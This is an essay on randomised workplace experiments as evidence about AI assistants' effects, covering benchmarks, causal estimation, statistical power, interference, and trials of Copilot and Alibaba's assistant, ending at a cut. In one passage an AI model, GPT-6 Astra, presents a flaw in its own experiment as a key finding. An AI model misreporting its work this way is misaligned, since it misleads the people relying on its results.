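# Randomised workplace experiments as evidence about the real effects of AI assistants

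## What benchmarks and laboratory tests leave unmeasured

In a randomised workplace experiment, a firm gives an AI tool to randomly chosen workers and compares their work with that of colleagues who lack it. Economists use these experiments to estimate what AI changes in real jobs: how much people get done, how many mistakes reach customers, and which workers gain. The results also matter to people who judge the safety of AI systems, because a system's benefits and harms occur where people use it.

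An insurance company with two hundred clerks who answer letters from policyholders might consider buying access to a language model with excellent test scores. Its managers would want to know whether letters will go out faster, whether more of them will contain mistakes, and whether the clerks will learn from the tool or forget how to work without it. The managers can't learn this from the scores, because nobody at the company took part in the tests. Firms often go ahead anyway. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading American law firm whose lawyers spent more than a year trying out a custom-built AI assistant, apparently without rigorous measures of its effect on productivity.

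### Kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The evaluator also keeps the instructions the same and changes only the model. Usually no human worker is involved.

In a laboratory experiment, researchers recruit participants, give the AI tool to some of them, and set the task, the time limit and the pay. The participants decide how to use the tool. In a field experiment, people do their ordinary work with their usual tools, pay and customers, and the researchers control little beyond who gets the AI. In an observational study, the researchers do not control even that. They collect records or survey answers from people who took up AI by their own choice or their manager's, then try to adjust for the ways those people already differed from people who did not.

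Because that adjustment is hard, experimenters use random assignment, which means deciding by chance who or what gets the AI tool. If the insurer asked for volunteers, its keenest clerks would probably come forward, and if they were already the fastest, the insurer would mistake their speed for an effect of the tool. If a computer instead picks a hundred of the two hundred clerks at random, both groups will include keen and reluctant clerks, and they will differ at the start only by chance. The hundred clerks without the tool form the comparison group. In other experiments, the comparison group gets the tool later or gets a different version of it, and it may consist of tasks or teams instead of individual workers.

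*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluation methods by the effects they can measure. Benchmarks suit first-order questions, which concern a system's immediate output, such as how often it gives the most accurate answer. Whether AI assistants improve the quality of work is a second-order question, about what happens once people use the system. The paper assigns this question to programme evaluation, the study of whether an intervention works in practice. Workplace experiments are a form of programme evaluation.

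Economists borrowed randomised trials from medicine. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis in which random numbers in sealed envelopes determined who got the drug and who got bed rest alone. Decades later, economists were running trials inside companies. In *Does Working from Home Work?*, Bloom, Liang and colleagues (2015) studied volunteers at a Chinese travel agency's call centre. Those with even-numbered birthdays worked from home for nine months, and the rest stayed in the office.

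*Field Experiments* (Harrison and List, 2004) gave economists terms for experiments that fall between the laboratory and the workplace. It classifies them by their participants, what those participants know, the task and goods involved, the stakes and the setting. A conventional laboratory experiment typically gives students an abstract task. An "artefactual" field experiment gives that task to people from the relevant trade, and a "framed" one adds something real, such as the actual job or its stakes. In a "natural" field experiment, people do what they would normally do, unaware that they are in a study. AI experiments can only approach this last condition, because a clerk will notice a new assistant on the screen even if nobody mentions a study, and no one has devised a placebo for it.

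Researchers then ask whether any such study is valid in three senses. Construct validity is whether the study measures what it is meant to measure. If the insurer counts letters sent, and clerks with the tool start splitting one answer into two letters, the count goes up but no extra customers get help. Internal validity is whether the causal claim holds within the study. It fails if, for example, everyone with the tool happens to sit in the quieter office. External validity is whether the result carries over to other settings, such as another insurer, another kind of letter, or next year's model.

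Benchmarks seem strongest on internal validity, because every model faces the same tasks. But Ho and colleagues point out that data leakage can weaken even this, when test material enters a model's training data and inflates its score. A field experiment has a better claim to external validity than a benchmark, though results from a single firm may not apply to others.

### From a score to an effect

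Suppose the insurer's clerks spend ten hours of a forty-hour week drafting letters, and the model cuts drafting time by 60% in a test. At that rate, it would save each clerk six hours a week, or 15% of working time. (All the figures for the insurer are invented.)

Some clerks will ignore the tool. If only half use it, the average saving drops to three hours. Users won't use it for everything, and if they use it for two letters in three, the average drops to two hours. They also have to read and correct the drafts. If this takes up a quarter of the remaining saving, the firm is left with an hour and a half per clerk, just under 4% of the week, even though the model performs as well as it did in the test. The saving could also be larger than the test suggested, if clerks found uses that no test covered, or the tool could slow them down. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025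 that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

Whether an AI model makes a company's letters more accurate depends on how many of the model's errors the clerks catch. Suppose 5 in 100 of the model's drafts contain an error, and clerks working alone send out 3 wrong letters in 100. If clerks catch four out of five of the model's errors, 1 letter in 100 reaches a policyholder with a mistake. If they catch one in five, 4 do. The same model makes the company more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. Laboratory studies give some reason to worry about how many errors clerks would catch. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) warn that some gains in controlled experiments may come from "passive pasting", where participants hand in AI output unchanged. This harms no one in a laboratory, but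 at the insurer it would send the model's errors to customers.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how a researcher there asked an AI agent to move a finished article onto the group's newsletter site. The agent, a system that carries out tasks itself, copied the main text correctly but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post to more than ten thousand subscribers, while the researcher watched in alarm. A benchmark would have counted this as one failed item, regardless of how many people the mistake could have reached.

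Clerks and their managers decide how to use the saved hour and a half. They may answer more letters or write better ones, or the company may cut posts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found evidence from open-source software that developers with AI moved time from coordination to coding, while traditional companies often changed little about how they organised work, even where individuals became more productive. Automating one task can also make another the bottleneck. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance, and if a model took that over, the hard part would become following the conversation and asking good follow-ups.

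Colleagues and customers respond as well. Faster drafting at the insurer may leave a supervisor with a backlog of letters, and policyholders who get quick replies may write more often. Some effects appear only across a group. The same review reports that AI tends to improve individuals' creative work while making the group's output less varied, a loss that grading each piece separately would miss.

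A test that takes an afternoon cannot measure changes that happen over months. Clerks learn where the tool is weak, or they grow used to it and stop checking its output. New recruits may never learn to draft a letter unaided, and the supplier replaces the model.

### Tests built from real work

Some evaluators have tried to narrow this gap by building tests from actual jobs. In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning studies. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same context as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

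Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, meeting an average of 65% of the items on Epoch's scoring list. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports standard benchmark scores of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

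*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) treats a 65% score as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, and a reader in a hurry might well have believed it.

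Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. By then Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The October leaders had scored 169. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models in the new round, including the top two on the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

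These results come from one small employer, Epoch, which wrote and marked the tasks itself. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try (Epoch now partly automates that step), so the remaining tasks lean towards those that are still hard for models. More important for the insurer, Epoch allowed no human help, whereas an office would. Whether a draft that is two-thirds right saves a worker any time depends on how long the worker needs to find and fix the rest, which Epoch did not set out to measure.

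The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale Labs built it from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's work on the same brief, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The best agent had a rate of 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which Clark (2026) discussed in *Import AI 464* in early July 2026, gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. That November, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

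That is very fast progress, but better models account for only part of it. The evaluators also improved the set-up around the models for the mid-2026 results, for instance by adding a second agent that criticises the first agent's work until the work passes its review or the money runs out.

Even so, the index scores only the finished product. It doesn't test what happens when a client changes the brief halfway, or measure how a designer's week changes when an agent does the first version. A project that narrowly fails might still have saved a professional a day's work. The pass rate also doesn't show whether an ordinary client would notice the failures. When asked for a 3D model and images of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. An evaluator who opened the 3D file could see that the two didn't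 match, but a busy client might have looked only at the picture.

The Center for AI Safety had the same problem when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators had found 6.25%. The judge's figure lacked construct validity because it no longer measured what a paying client would accept.

Laboratory experiments include human users, but their results still differ from those in the field. In a September 2025 review, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put productivity gains at roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. The two sets of studies covered different tasks, workers and tools, so the gap does not show how much a laboratory gain would shrink in a real workplace. Most of the tools were based on OpenAI's GPT models of the time. The choice of tasks is also part of the problem, because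 more than 70% of the experiments used simple ones. The review counts a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much context it needs.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful. Ho and colleagues, who are critical of them, grant that they are standardised, scalable and reproducible. They also cost less than field experiments. Even on the Remote Labor Index, an expensive benchmark, the evaluators capped spending on the AI at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, plus the cost of human judging. A field experiment can occupy a workforce for months and yield an estimate for one tool in one firm. The best automation rate on the index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, so that tool may be out of date before the economists finish their analysis.

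Benchmarks are also good at ranking models. The AI judge that inflated GPT-5.5's score still placed the models in nearly the right order. That order may be enough for a buyer choosing between two products or a researcher following a trend.

Benchmarks are also available before release, when a developer has to decide whether a model is safe for anyone to use. Developers should find out whether a model helps people build weapons before it reaches a workplace trial. To measure what people could do with a model's help, researchers can also run pre-release tests with human participants. Human uplift trials in biology, for example, compare what participants achieve with and without AI.

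The slow economic effects of AI are weaker evidence against benchmarks than they may seem. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that models had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. It concluded that the benchmark was falling short as an early sign of automation, and blamed the clean, self-contained tasks that benchmarks need if evaluators are to run them quickly and often. That explanation is plausible, but the benchmark may also accurately measure what models can do while most firms have yet to use them. Researchers cannot separate the two explanations with economy-wide figures, but they can with a comparison inside a firm, where they see who used the tool and what changed when they did.

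Such a comparison needs an employer that is willing to make it and has the right to do so. Ho and colleagues describe a law school, with experts in AI governance on its faculty, that was about to license a new AI platform when it found that the contract prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations.

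## How random assignment inside a firm identifies an effect

Consider a hypothetical firm with 1,000 office workers and 500 licences for an AI tool that sorts and drafts email. A computer picks at random who gets a licence. Some months later, the workers with licences spend an average of 10.6 hours a week on email, and the others spend 12.0. To conclude that the licences saved 1.4 hours a week, the firm has to infer how long the workers with licences would have spent on email without them, which nobody observed.

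### Two outcomes for each worker

Each worker has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the hours she would spend on email each week if the firm offered her the tool, and Y(0) is the hours she would spend if it did not. The effect on her is the difference between the two, but the firm can observe only one. If the firm offers her the tool and she spends nine hours a week on email, nobody can find out how many she would have spent without the offer. Her hours from last year are not a reliable substitute, because her workload may have changed since. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, base their guide to the methods on this framework and quote the statistician Paul Holland's name for the difficulty, the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

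The average effect is easier to estimate than any one worker's. It equals the average of Y(1) across all 1,000 workers minus the average of Y(0). The 500 workers without licences are a random half of the workforce, so their average outcome is a fair estimate of the average Y(0) for everybody, including the 500 workers whose Y(0) was not observed. Likewise, the average outcome of the workers with licences is a fair estimate of the average Y(1). A single draw can still put too many fast typists in one group, but the errors average to zero over all possible draws.

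Athey and Imbens treat each worker's two potential outcomes, with and without the tool, as fixed and only the draw as random. The estimate is then uncertain even when the whole workforce takes part, because half of the potential outcomes are always missing. This view also leads to a simple test. If the tool made no difference to anyone, each worker's hours would have been the same under any draw. A computer can therefore repeat the draw thousands of times on the recorded hours and count how often chance alone produces a gap of at least 1.4 hours. Athey and Imbens apply this test to an American job-training experiment with 445 participants, in which trainees later earned $1,790 more on average than non-trainees. Only 0.44% of the repeated draws produced a gap that large.

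### The effect of access and the effect of use

Many workers who get a licence hardly touch it. In the invented firm, 40% of those with an offer use the tool regularly, and so do 5% of the others, who got hold of it some other way. The 1.4 hours is therefore the effect of access, also known as the intention-to-treat effect:

effect of access = average outcome with the offer − average outcome without it

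The effect of use, or local average treatment effect, comes from dividing this by the difference in take-up, the share of people who use the tool regularly:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ difference in take-up = 1.4 ÷ (0.40 − 0.05) = 4.0 hours a week

The division works because the offer changes only some workers' use of the tool. Five per cent use it regularly with or without an offer (economists call them always-takers), and 60% don't use it regularly even with one (never-takers). The remaining 35%, the compliers, use it regularly only if they get an offer. Random assignment puts about the same mix of workers in both groups, so if the offer changes nothing for always-takers and never-takers, the compliers must account for the whole gap between the groups. The offer saves the 500 workers who received it a total of 700 hours a week. Since 175 of them are compliers, each complier saves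 an average of four hours a week.

The simpler comparison, between people who use the tool and people who don't, can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose the compliers spend 15 hours a week on email without the tool and 11 with it, because they have heavy inboxes. The never-takers spend 10 hours, and the always-takers spend 15 even with the tool. These figures reproduce the averages of 12.0 and 10.6. Yet across the firm, regular users spend 11.9 hours a week on email and everyone else spends 11.1, so the tool seems to add three quarters of an hour. Some analysts instead drop everyone who did not follow their assignment, which in this example would shrink the estimated reduction to about 20 minutes. Random assignment justifies neither method, because the firm randomised who was offered the tool, but workers chose whether to use it.

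A manager considering buying more licences needs to know the effect of access, because some of the new licences will go unused. The effect of use is more helpful to a manager who thinks training could raise take-up. Athey and Imbens note that researchers generally expect the effect of use to carry over better to new settings, though no formal result proves this. The effect of use also describes only the compliers, so the experiment cannot show how making the tool compulsory would affect the 60% who chose not to use it.

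*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half were assigned access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Access cut time on email by 1.29 hours a week, from an average of 11.65. Regular use, defined as use in at least half of the weeks, cut it by 3.56 hours. The ratio of the two estimates implies that access raised regular use by about 36 percentage points.

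### How the division can go wrong

Estimating the effect of use requires two assumptions that random assignment does not guarantee. One, which economists call the exclusion restriction, is that assignment affects outcomes only through use. This may fail if, for example, a manager expects more from everyone with a licence, including those who never open the tool, or workers who miss out become resentful. Training can also violate it. Dillon and colleagues found that workers with licences attended more large meetings, mostly in the first month, and suspect that these were training sessions for Copilot. Dividing that increase by take-up would attribute it to use of the tool, even though workers may have been invited because they had a licence.

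The definition of "regular use" causes a less obvious failure. Suppose that 250 of the 300 never-takers with an offer open the tool now and then and save half an hour a week each, which accounts for 125 of the 700 hours saved. Dividing all 700 hours among the 175 compliers still gives 4.0 hours each, when the true figure is about 3.3. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) describes the general problem that once researchers turn a graded treatment into a yes or no, some people's outcomes change while their recorded status stays the same. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) gives the example of recording years of schooling as a college degree or no degree, where two extra years may raise someone's pay without making them a graduate.

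This matters for the Copilot estimate because over 90% of workers assigned a licence used it at least once. If the occasional users saved any time, 3.56 hours is probably too high for regular users. Counting anyone who ever opened the tool as a user would avoid this problem, but the effect of use would then be almost the same as the effect of access, and we would learn little about habitual use.

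Researchers can also measure how much each worker uses an assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in January and February 2024. The company gave an assistant based on its Qwen models to about half of 5,940 recently hired customer service workers, who could send its suggestions, edit them or ignore them. The researchers measured use as the share of a day's chats in which a worker sent or edited a suggestion. Access raised that share by 25.4 percentage points and cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 8.2%. Dividing the cut in time by the rise in use gives a cut of 32.3% for a worker who goes from never using the assistant to using it in every chat. Few workers used it that much, so the 32.3% figure is partly a projection.

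Ni and colleagues also looked for direct effects of assignment among workers who had the assistant but never used it, and found no statistically significant ones. The estimate for speed is reassuringly close to zero, but the estimate for customer ratings is less reassuring. Never-users' ratings rose by an estimated 0.039 points on a five-point scale, almost as much as the 0.042 points for everyone with access. The estimate for never-users is too imprecise to show whether something other than use raised the ratings.

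The other assumption, monotonicity, is that nobody uses the tool less because the firm offered it. Athey and Imbens find this very plausible in most randomised experiments, and at Alibaba it held automatically, since nobody could use the assistant without access. It is less plausible where workers have their own chatbots. In the invented firm, 3% of the workers might already save eight hours a week with a private account, and give it up when the firm offers a licensed version that logs what they type. Their losses would cancel part of the gains of the workers who take up the tool. Those workers would make up 38% of the staff and save about 4.3 hours a week each, but the formula would still give 4.0.

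### How small an effect the firm could detect

Before buying the licences, the firm should ask whether 1,000 workers are enough. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would probably detect. By convention, "probably" means four times out of five, and "detect" means passing a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. With N workers split evenly, the formula is:

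minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(4/N) standard deviations

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a gap needs to pass the test. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for a true effect to pass in 80% of draws. For 1,000 workers, this gives 2.8 × √(4/1000), or about 0.18 standard deviations. If weekly email hours have a standard deviation of six hours, the firm could detect a saving of about 1.1 hours. A true saving of 1.4 hours would pass the test in about 96% of draws.

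The minimum detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many workers. Unequal groups also reduce precision. Handing out 100 licences instead of 500 raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.18 to 0.30 standard deviations. Low take-up reduces statistical power the most. If half as many workers took up the tool because of the offer, the effect of access would fall from 1.4 hours to 0.7, and the firm would need four times the staff to have the same chance of detecting it. Measuring effects on rare mistakes, which matter most for safety, requires much larger samples still.

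Data from before the experiment can make up for a small workforce. Much of the variation in email hours comes from lasting differences between people that have nothing to do with the tool, such as those between a sales manager and an analyst. Adjusting for each worker's earlier hours removes that part of the noise. It multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation that the earlier data explain. If last year's hours explain 75% of the variation in this year's, the variance drops to a quarter and the minimum detectable effect halves, as if the firm had hired another 3,000 people. Athey and Imbens warn that the gain is often modest, because background characteristics tend to predict outcomes poorly. A worker's own record on the same measure is usually a better predictor than age or job title.

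Dillon and colleagues had at least four months of records from before the licences arrived. They used difference in differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. A plain comparison of the two groups would also have been unbiased, but much less precise. Difference in differences can introduce bias when groups start at different dates. Any adjustment has to use data from before the draw. The tool can change how many emails each worker reads, so adjusting for the current number might remove part of the effect from the estimate.

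Athey and Imbens prefer to deal with such differences in advance. The firm can group workers with similar email loads and assign them at random within each group, so that most of the heavy emailers can't end up on one side by chance. In one of their examples, researchers matched 16 classrooms into eight pairs and showed an educational television programme to one classroom in each pair. The estimated effect on later test scores had a standard error of 4.6 points when the analysis accounted for the pairing and 7.8 points when it didn't.

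Even a large experiment can be too small to answer some of its questions. Over half of the participants in the Copilot study were not regular users of Microsoft Word, which left 2,525 workers for the document analysis. Access to Copilot shortened the time to finish a document by an estimated five hours, from an average of 187, but the margin of error runs from about 19 hours faster to 9 hours slower. The effect is not statistically significant, but this does not show that Copilot did nothing for documents, because the experiment could not have ruled out a useful gain.

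### When colleagues affect each other

So far, we have assumed that each worker's hours depend only on her own offer. If they also depend on which other workers got an offer, she has one potential outcome for every possible assignment of offers instead of just two. With 1,000 workers, that is 2 to the power of 1,000 potential outcomes. Interference, an effect of one person's AI access on someone else's outcome, can bias the comparison in either direction.

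When workers with licences help colleagues without them, the experiment underestimates the gain from access. Suppose access saves a worker 1.4 hours a week compared with a firm where nobody has the tool. Workers with licences also share templates and summaries with colleagues without licences, who save half an hour each. The measured gap shrinks to 0.9 hours, and the estimated effect of use falls from 4.0 hours to 2.6. Yet the sharing raises the firm's total saving from 700 hours a week to 950.

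Competition for work instead makes the measured gap too large. Suppose the 1,000 workers answer customers from a shared queue, 50 each a week, and 50,000 customers write in every week. The tool lets the half who have it answer 55 each. No extra customers write in, so the comparison group answers only 45 each. The experiment shows a gain of ten customers per worker, or 22%, although the firm answers exactly as many as before. The gap would also be too large if workers with the tool wrote longer documents and left colleagues without it to read them.

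For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run human uplift studies in biology and other fields. The interviewees distinguished spillovers of this sort from contamination, where people in the comparison group get hold of the AI themselves. A patient in a drug trial can rarely get the drug elsewhere, but an office worker can open a chatbot on her phone. If the firm records such use, it can account for it when estimating the effect of using the AI, as the 5% in the example shows. Dividing by take-up does not correct for spillovers, because the colleagues who benefit never use the tool. It also cannot correct for use that nobody records. Dillon and colleagues could see who used Copilot but not who used ChatGPT, which had been public for almost a year when their study began.

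The interviewees suggested monitoring the comparison group, blocking AI websites, keeping the groups apart, and letting people admit to forbidden use afterwards without penalty. These measures suit a short study better than an ordinary office, where blocking websites for six months would change the job. The interviewees described a trade-off in which longer, more realistic studies give participants more chances to share what they learn.

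### Choosing what to randomise

The firm can limit interference by randomly assigning licences to whole teams instead of individuals, so that teammates can share tips without distorting the comparison. This reduces statistical power, because people on the same team resemble each other. They have the same manager and do the same kind of work, so a tenth teammate adds less information than a worker from another team.

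The design effect measures how much information is lost by assigning whole teams instead of individual workers. For teams of m people it is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the intra-team correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between teams. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The firm's 1,000 workers then provide about as much information as 526 workers assigned individually. The minimum detectable effect grows by the square root of 1.9, from 0.18 to about 0.24 standard deviations, or from 1.1 hours to just under 1.5. A true saving of 1.4 hours is now slightly below that minimum, and the chance of detecting it falls from 96% to 76%.

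Randomising whole sites makes small effects even harder to detect. With ten sites of 100 people and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes at the same site, the design effect is almost 6, and the firm could detect only effects of about 2.6 hours or more. That figure is optimistic because the formula is unreliable with so few sites. If one site is a head office with half the staff, all of those staff end up in the same group.

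The firm could also randomise customers or tasks instead of workers, switching the tool on for some and off for others. METR randomised tasks in its 2025 study of programmers. Each worker is then compared with herself, so differences between workers don't distort the comparison. But what she learns from using the tool on one task may also affect her work on tasks without it.

| What the firm assigns | Interference | Statistical power |
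|---|---|---|
| Workers | Tips and work pass between colleagues in different groups | High, since each worker is a separate draw |
| Teams | Sharing within a team does no harm, but teams may still compete for work | Lower, since teammates resemble each other |
| Sites | Little, unless sites share customers or a queue | Very low with few sites |
| Customers | One worker serves both groups and may carry lessons or saved time from one to the other | Often high, since customers are many and each worker is her own comparison |
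| Tasks | The same carry-over, plus delays where one task depends on another | Often high, but the result describes tasks and not the whole job |

The choice depends on which kind of interference is likely. At Alibaba, 84% of the official customer service staff worked remotely, and Ni and colleagues report that one worker's performance did not directly affect another's, so assigning individuals was reasonable. Measuring the main outcomes per chat also helped. Counting the chats each worker handled would have been riskier, because faster workers might have drawn more customers from the shared pool.

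A firm can also measure interference by varying how many people on each team get the tool. It might give licences to nobody on some teams, half the members of others and everyone on the rest. Any difference between workers without licences on the half-equipped teams and workers on the teams with none is then a spillover. Dillon and colleagues did not design their experiment to vary this, but they checked whether Copilot's effects differed for people with more close colleagues who had it, and found no significant differences. Even in the group with more such colleagues, only 37% of close coworkers had access on average, so the study provides little evidence about fully equipped teams.

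### What an average conceals

An average saving of four hours among compliers could mean that each saves four, or that three quarters save six and the rest lose two. The data cannot directly distinguish the two cases, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same worker. Researchers can only compare averages between groups they can identify in advance, such as new and experienced staff.

Ni and colleagues divided Alibaba's workers into fifths by their pre-experiment customer ratings. Access to the assistant raised ratings by only 0.042 points on average, but it raised them by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem within three days. A manager who knew only the average would have given everyone the assistant, including the workers whose service it seemed to make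 worse.

These effects may be overstated, however, because of regression to the mean. Some workers land in the bottom fifth after a bad month and would recover without any help, while some in the top fifth had a lucky month and would slip back. A random comparison group solves this problem as long as researchers compare bottom-fifth workers who have access with bottom-fifth workers who don't. The published estimates adjust for each worker's average and for each day, but list no separate adjustment for how each fifth would have changed over time. The ratings of bottom-fifth workers with access rose from 2.18 to 2.98, a raw increase of 0.80 that is nearly as large as the reported effect. Some of that increase may be recovery that would have happened anyway, and the decline at the top may be partly a return to normal.

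Other evidence that the assistant harmed top workers is less exposed to this problem. Workers in the top fifth who used the assistant took an estimated 8.6% longer to reply to customers, and the researchers had not used reply time to sort workers. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once.

Researchers who test enough subgroups will also get false findings. Athey and Imbens imagine an experiment that records 100 characteristics, none of them related to the effect. About five would still seem to matter at the usual 5% threshold. With only 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Researchers can guard against this by naming the subgroups before seeing any results, or by demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Dillon and colleagues tested many outcomes and reported q-values, which limit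 the expected share of false alarms among significant findings.

Neither precaution makes it easier to detect differences between small subgroups. If the invented firm splits its 1,000 workers into halves, the smallest difference in effects it can reliably detect between them is about 2.1 hours, twice the smallest effect it can detect across the whole workforce. Between two groups of 200 workers each, it is 3.4 hours. Even if the tool saves 1.4 hours on average, it could help one fifth of the workers a good deal and slow another fifth down, and the firm would probably miss the difference.

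## Experiments that give AI assistants to some workers and not others

Between September 2022 and October 2024, dozens of large companies tested AI assistants in randomised trials with their own staff. Most of the trials involved thousands of people. In software, even that was barely enough to detect an effect, because programmers' recorded output varies so much from week to week.

### Programmers at three companies

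In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025, published in *Management Science* in 2026), Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the services company Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. GitHub built the tool with OpenAI, and the version tested suggested code as programmers typed, much as a phone suggests the next word.

In September 2022 Microsoft emailed about half of 1,746 developers, most of them in the United States, and invited them to sign up for the tool. It randomised some developers individually and others by team. Accenture started in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia, and it also offered training and asked managers to encourage use. The manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers in the autumn of 2023 but randomised the order of the teams, so some teams had the tool six weeks before others. After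 the researchers removed people who had left, changed jobs or already had the tool, 4,867 developers remained across the three experiments.

Across three trials combined, developers who used Copilot completed 26.08% more tasks a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 6% to 46%. A company would probably make very different hiring plans if it expected 6% rather than 46%, and the combined estimate is too imprecise to show which is closer to the truth.

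Low take-up is one reason for the wide interval. Only 8.5% of the invited Microsoft developers signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 brought take-up to 42.5%, but in April Microsoft ended the trial early because developers in the comparison group were asking for the tool. As a result, most developers in both groups worked without the tool for most of the trial's eight months.

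Cui and colleagues also give simpler estimates for Microsoft and Accenture, the two companies that kept a comparison group without the tool for months. These estimates use only data from the weeks before that group got access. The table adds 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Trial | Effect of access on completed tasks | Effect of use on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
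| Microsoft, first 29 weeks | +3.9% (−4% to +11%) | +22% (−21% to +65%) |
| Accenture, first 21 weeks | +9.4% (−10% to +28%) | +19% (−19% to +56%) |
| Both | +4.7% (−2% to +12%) | +20% (−8% to +48%) |

Every interval includes zero. The headline estimate is more precise because it adds the manufacturer and gives more weight to the periods when the groups differed most in their use of Copilot. The weighting is reasonable because weeks in which hardly anyone had the tool provide little information about its effect, but it was one of several defensible choices, and nobody had registered an analysis plan before the trials began. The 4.7% estimate is the relevant one for a manager who wants to know how an invitation to use Copilot affected a whole group's output, and it could easily be due to chance.

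The headline figure also excludes a fourth trial, an earlier experiment that Accenture abandoned in April 2023, the month it laid off 19,000 employees, including 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who stayed, the estimated effect on completed tasks was −39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Cui and colleagues had good reason to exclude this result, because Microsoft had kept no record of whether the comparison group was using Copilot in the first months. But if we include it and weight each estimate by its precision, the overall gain falls from 26% to about 21%, with an interval from 2% to 41%.

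### What a completed task counts

The "task" in these trials is a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews before it joins the shared code. Companies already record pull requests, so researchers can count them without disturbing anyone. Developers complete few of them. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 a week before the trial, so a 26% gain means one more every four or five weeks. Accenture's averaged 0.13, partly because their changes go into clients' live software and must pass several reviews. The same percentage gain there would mean one more about every 30 weeks.

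Pull requests range from typo fixes to major features. Cui and colleagues argue that the typical size of a request stays fairly stable within an organisation, which is plausible as long as nothing changes how programmers divide up their work, but Copilot might. If a programmer using it sends three small requests instead of one large one, the count triples even though the software is no better. The count would understate her gain if she instead put more into each request.

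The researchers also counted commits (the smaller changes a programmer saves along the way) and builds (attempts to compile the code). Use of Copilot raised commits by 13.55% (standard error 10.0 points) and builds by 38.38% (standard error 12.55 points). These estimates are too imprecise to read much into the difference between them, and builds are a doubtful measure of output anyway. At Accenture, access to Copilot raised the number of builds by 56% and lowered the share that succeeded by about 10%, though the evidence for the lower success rate is weak. Programmers may have been accepting suggestions and compiling the code to see whether they worked, in which case some of the extra builds reflect time spent checking Copilot.

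Less experienced developers were more likely to take up Copilot and gained more from it. The researchers had data on tenure and seniority only at Microsoft, which was also the only place they could see any sign of quality, such as whether a reviewer approved the change.

### Office workers and their email

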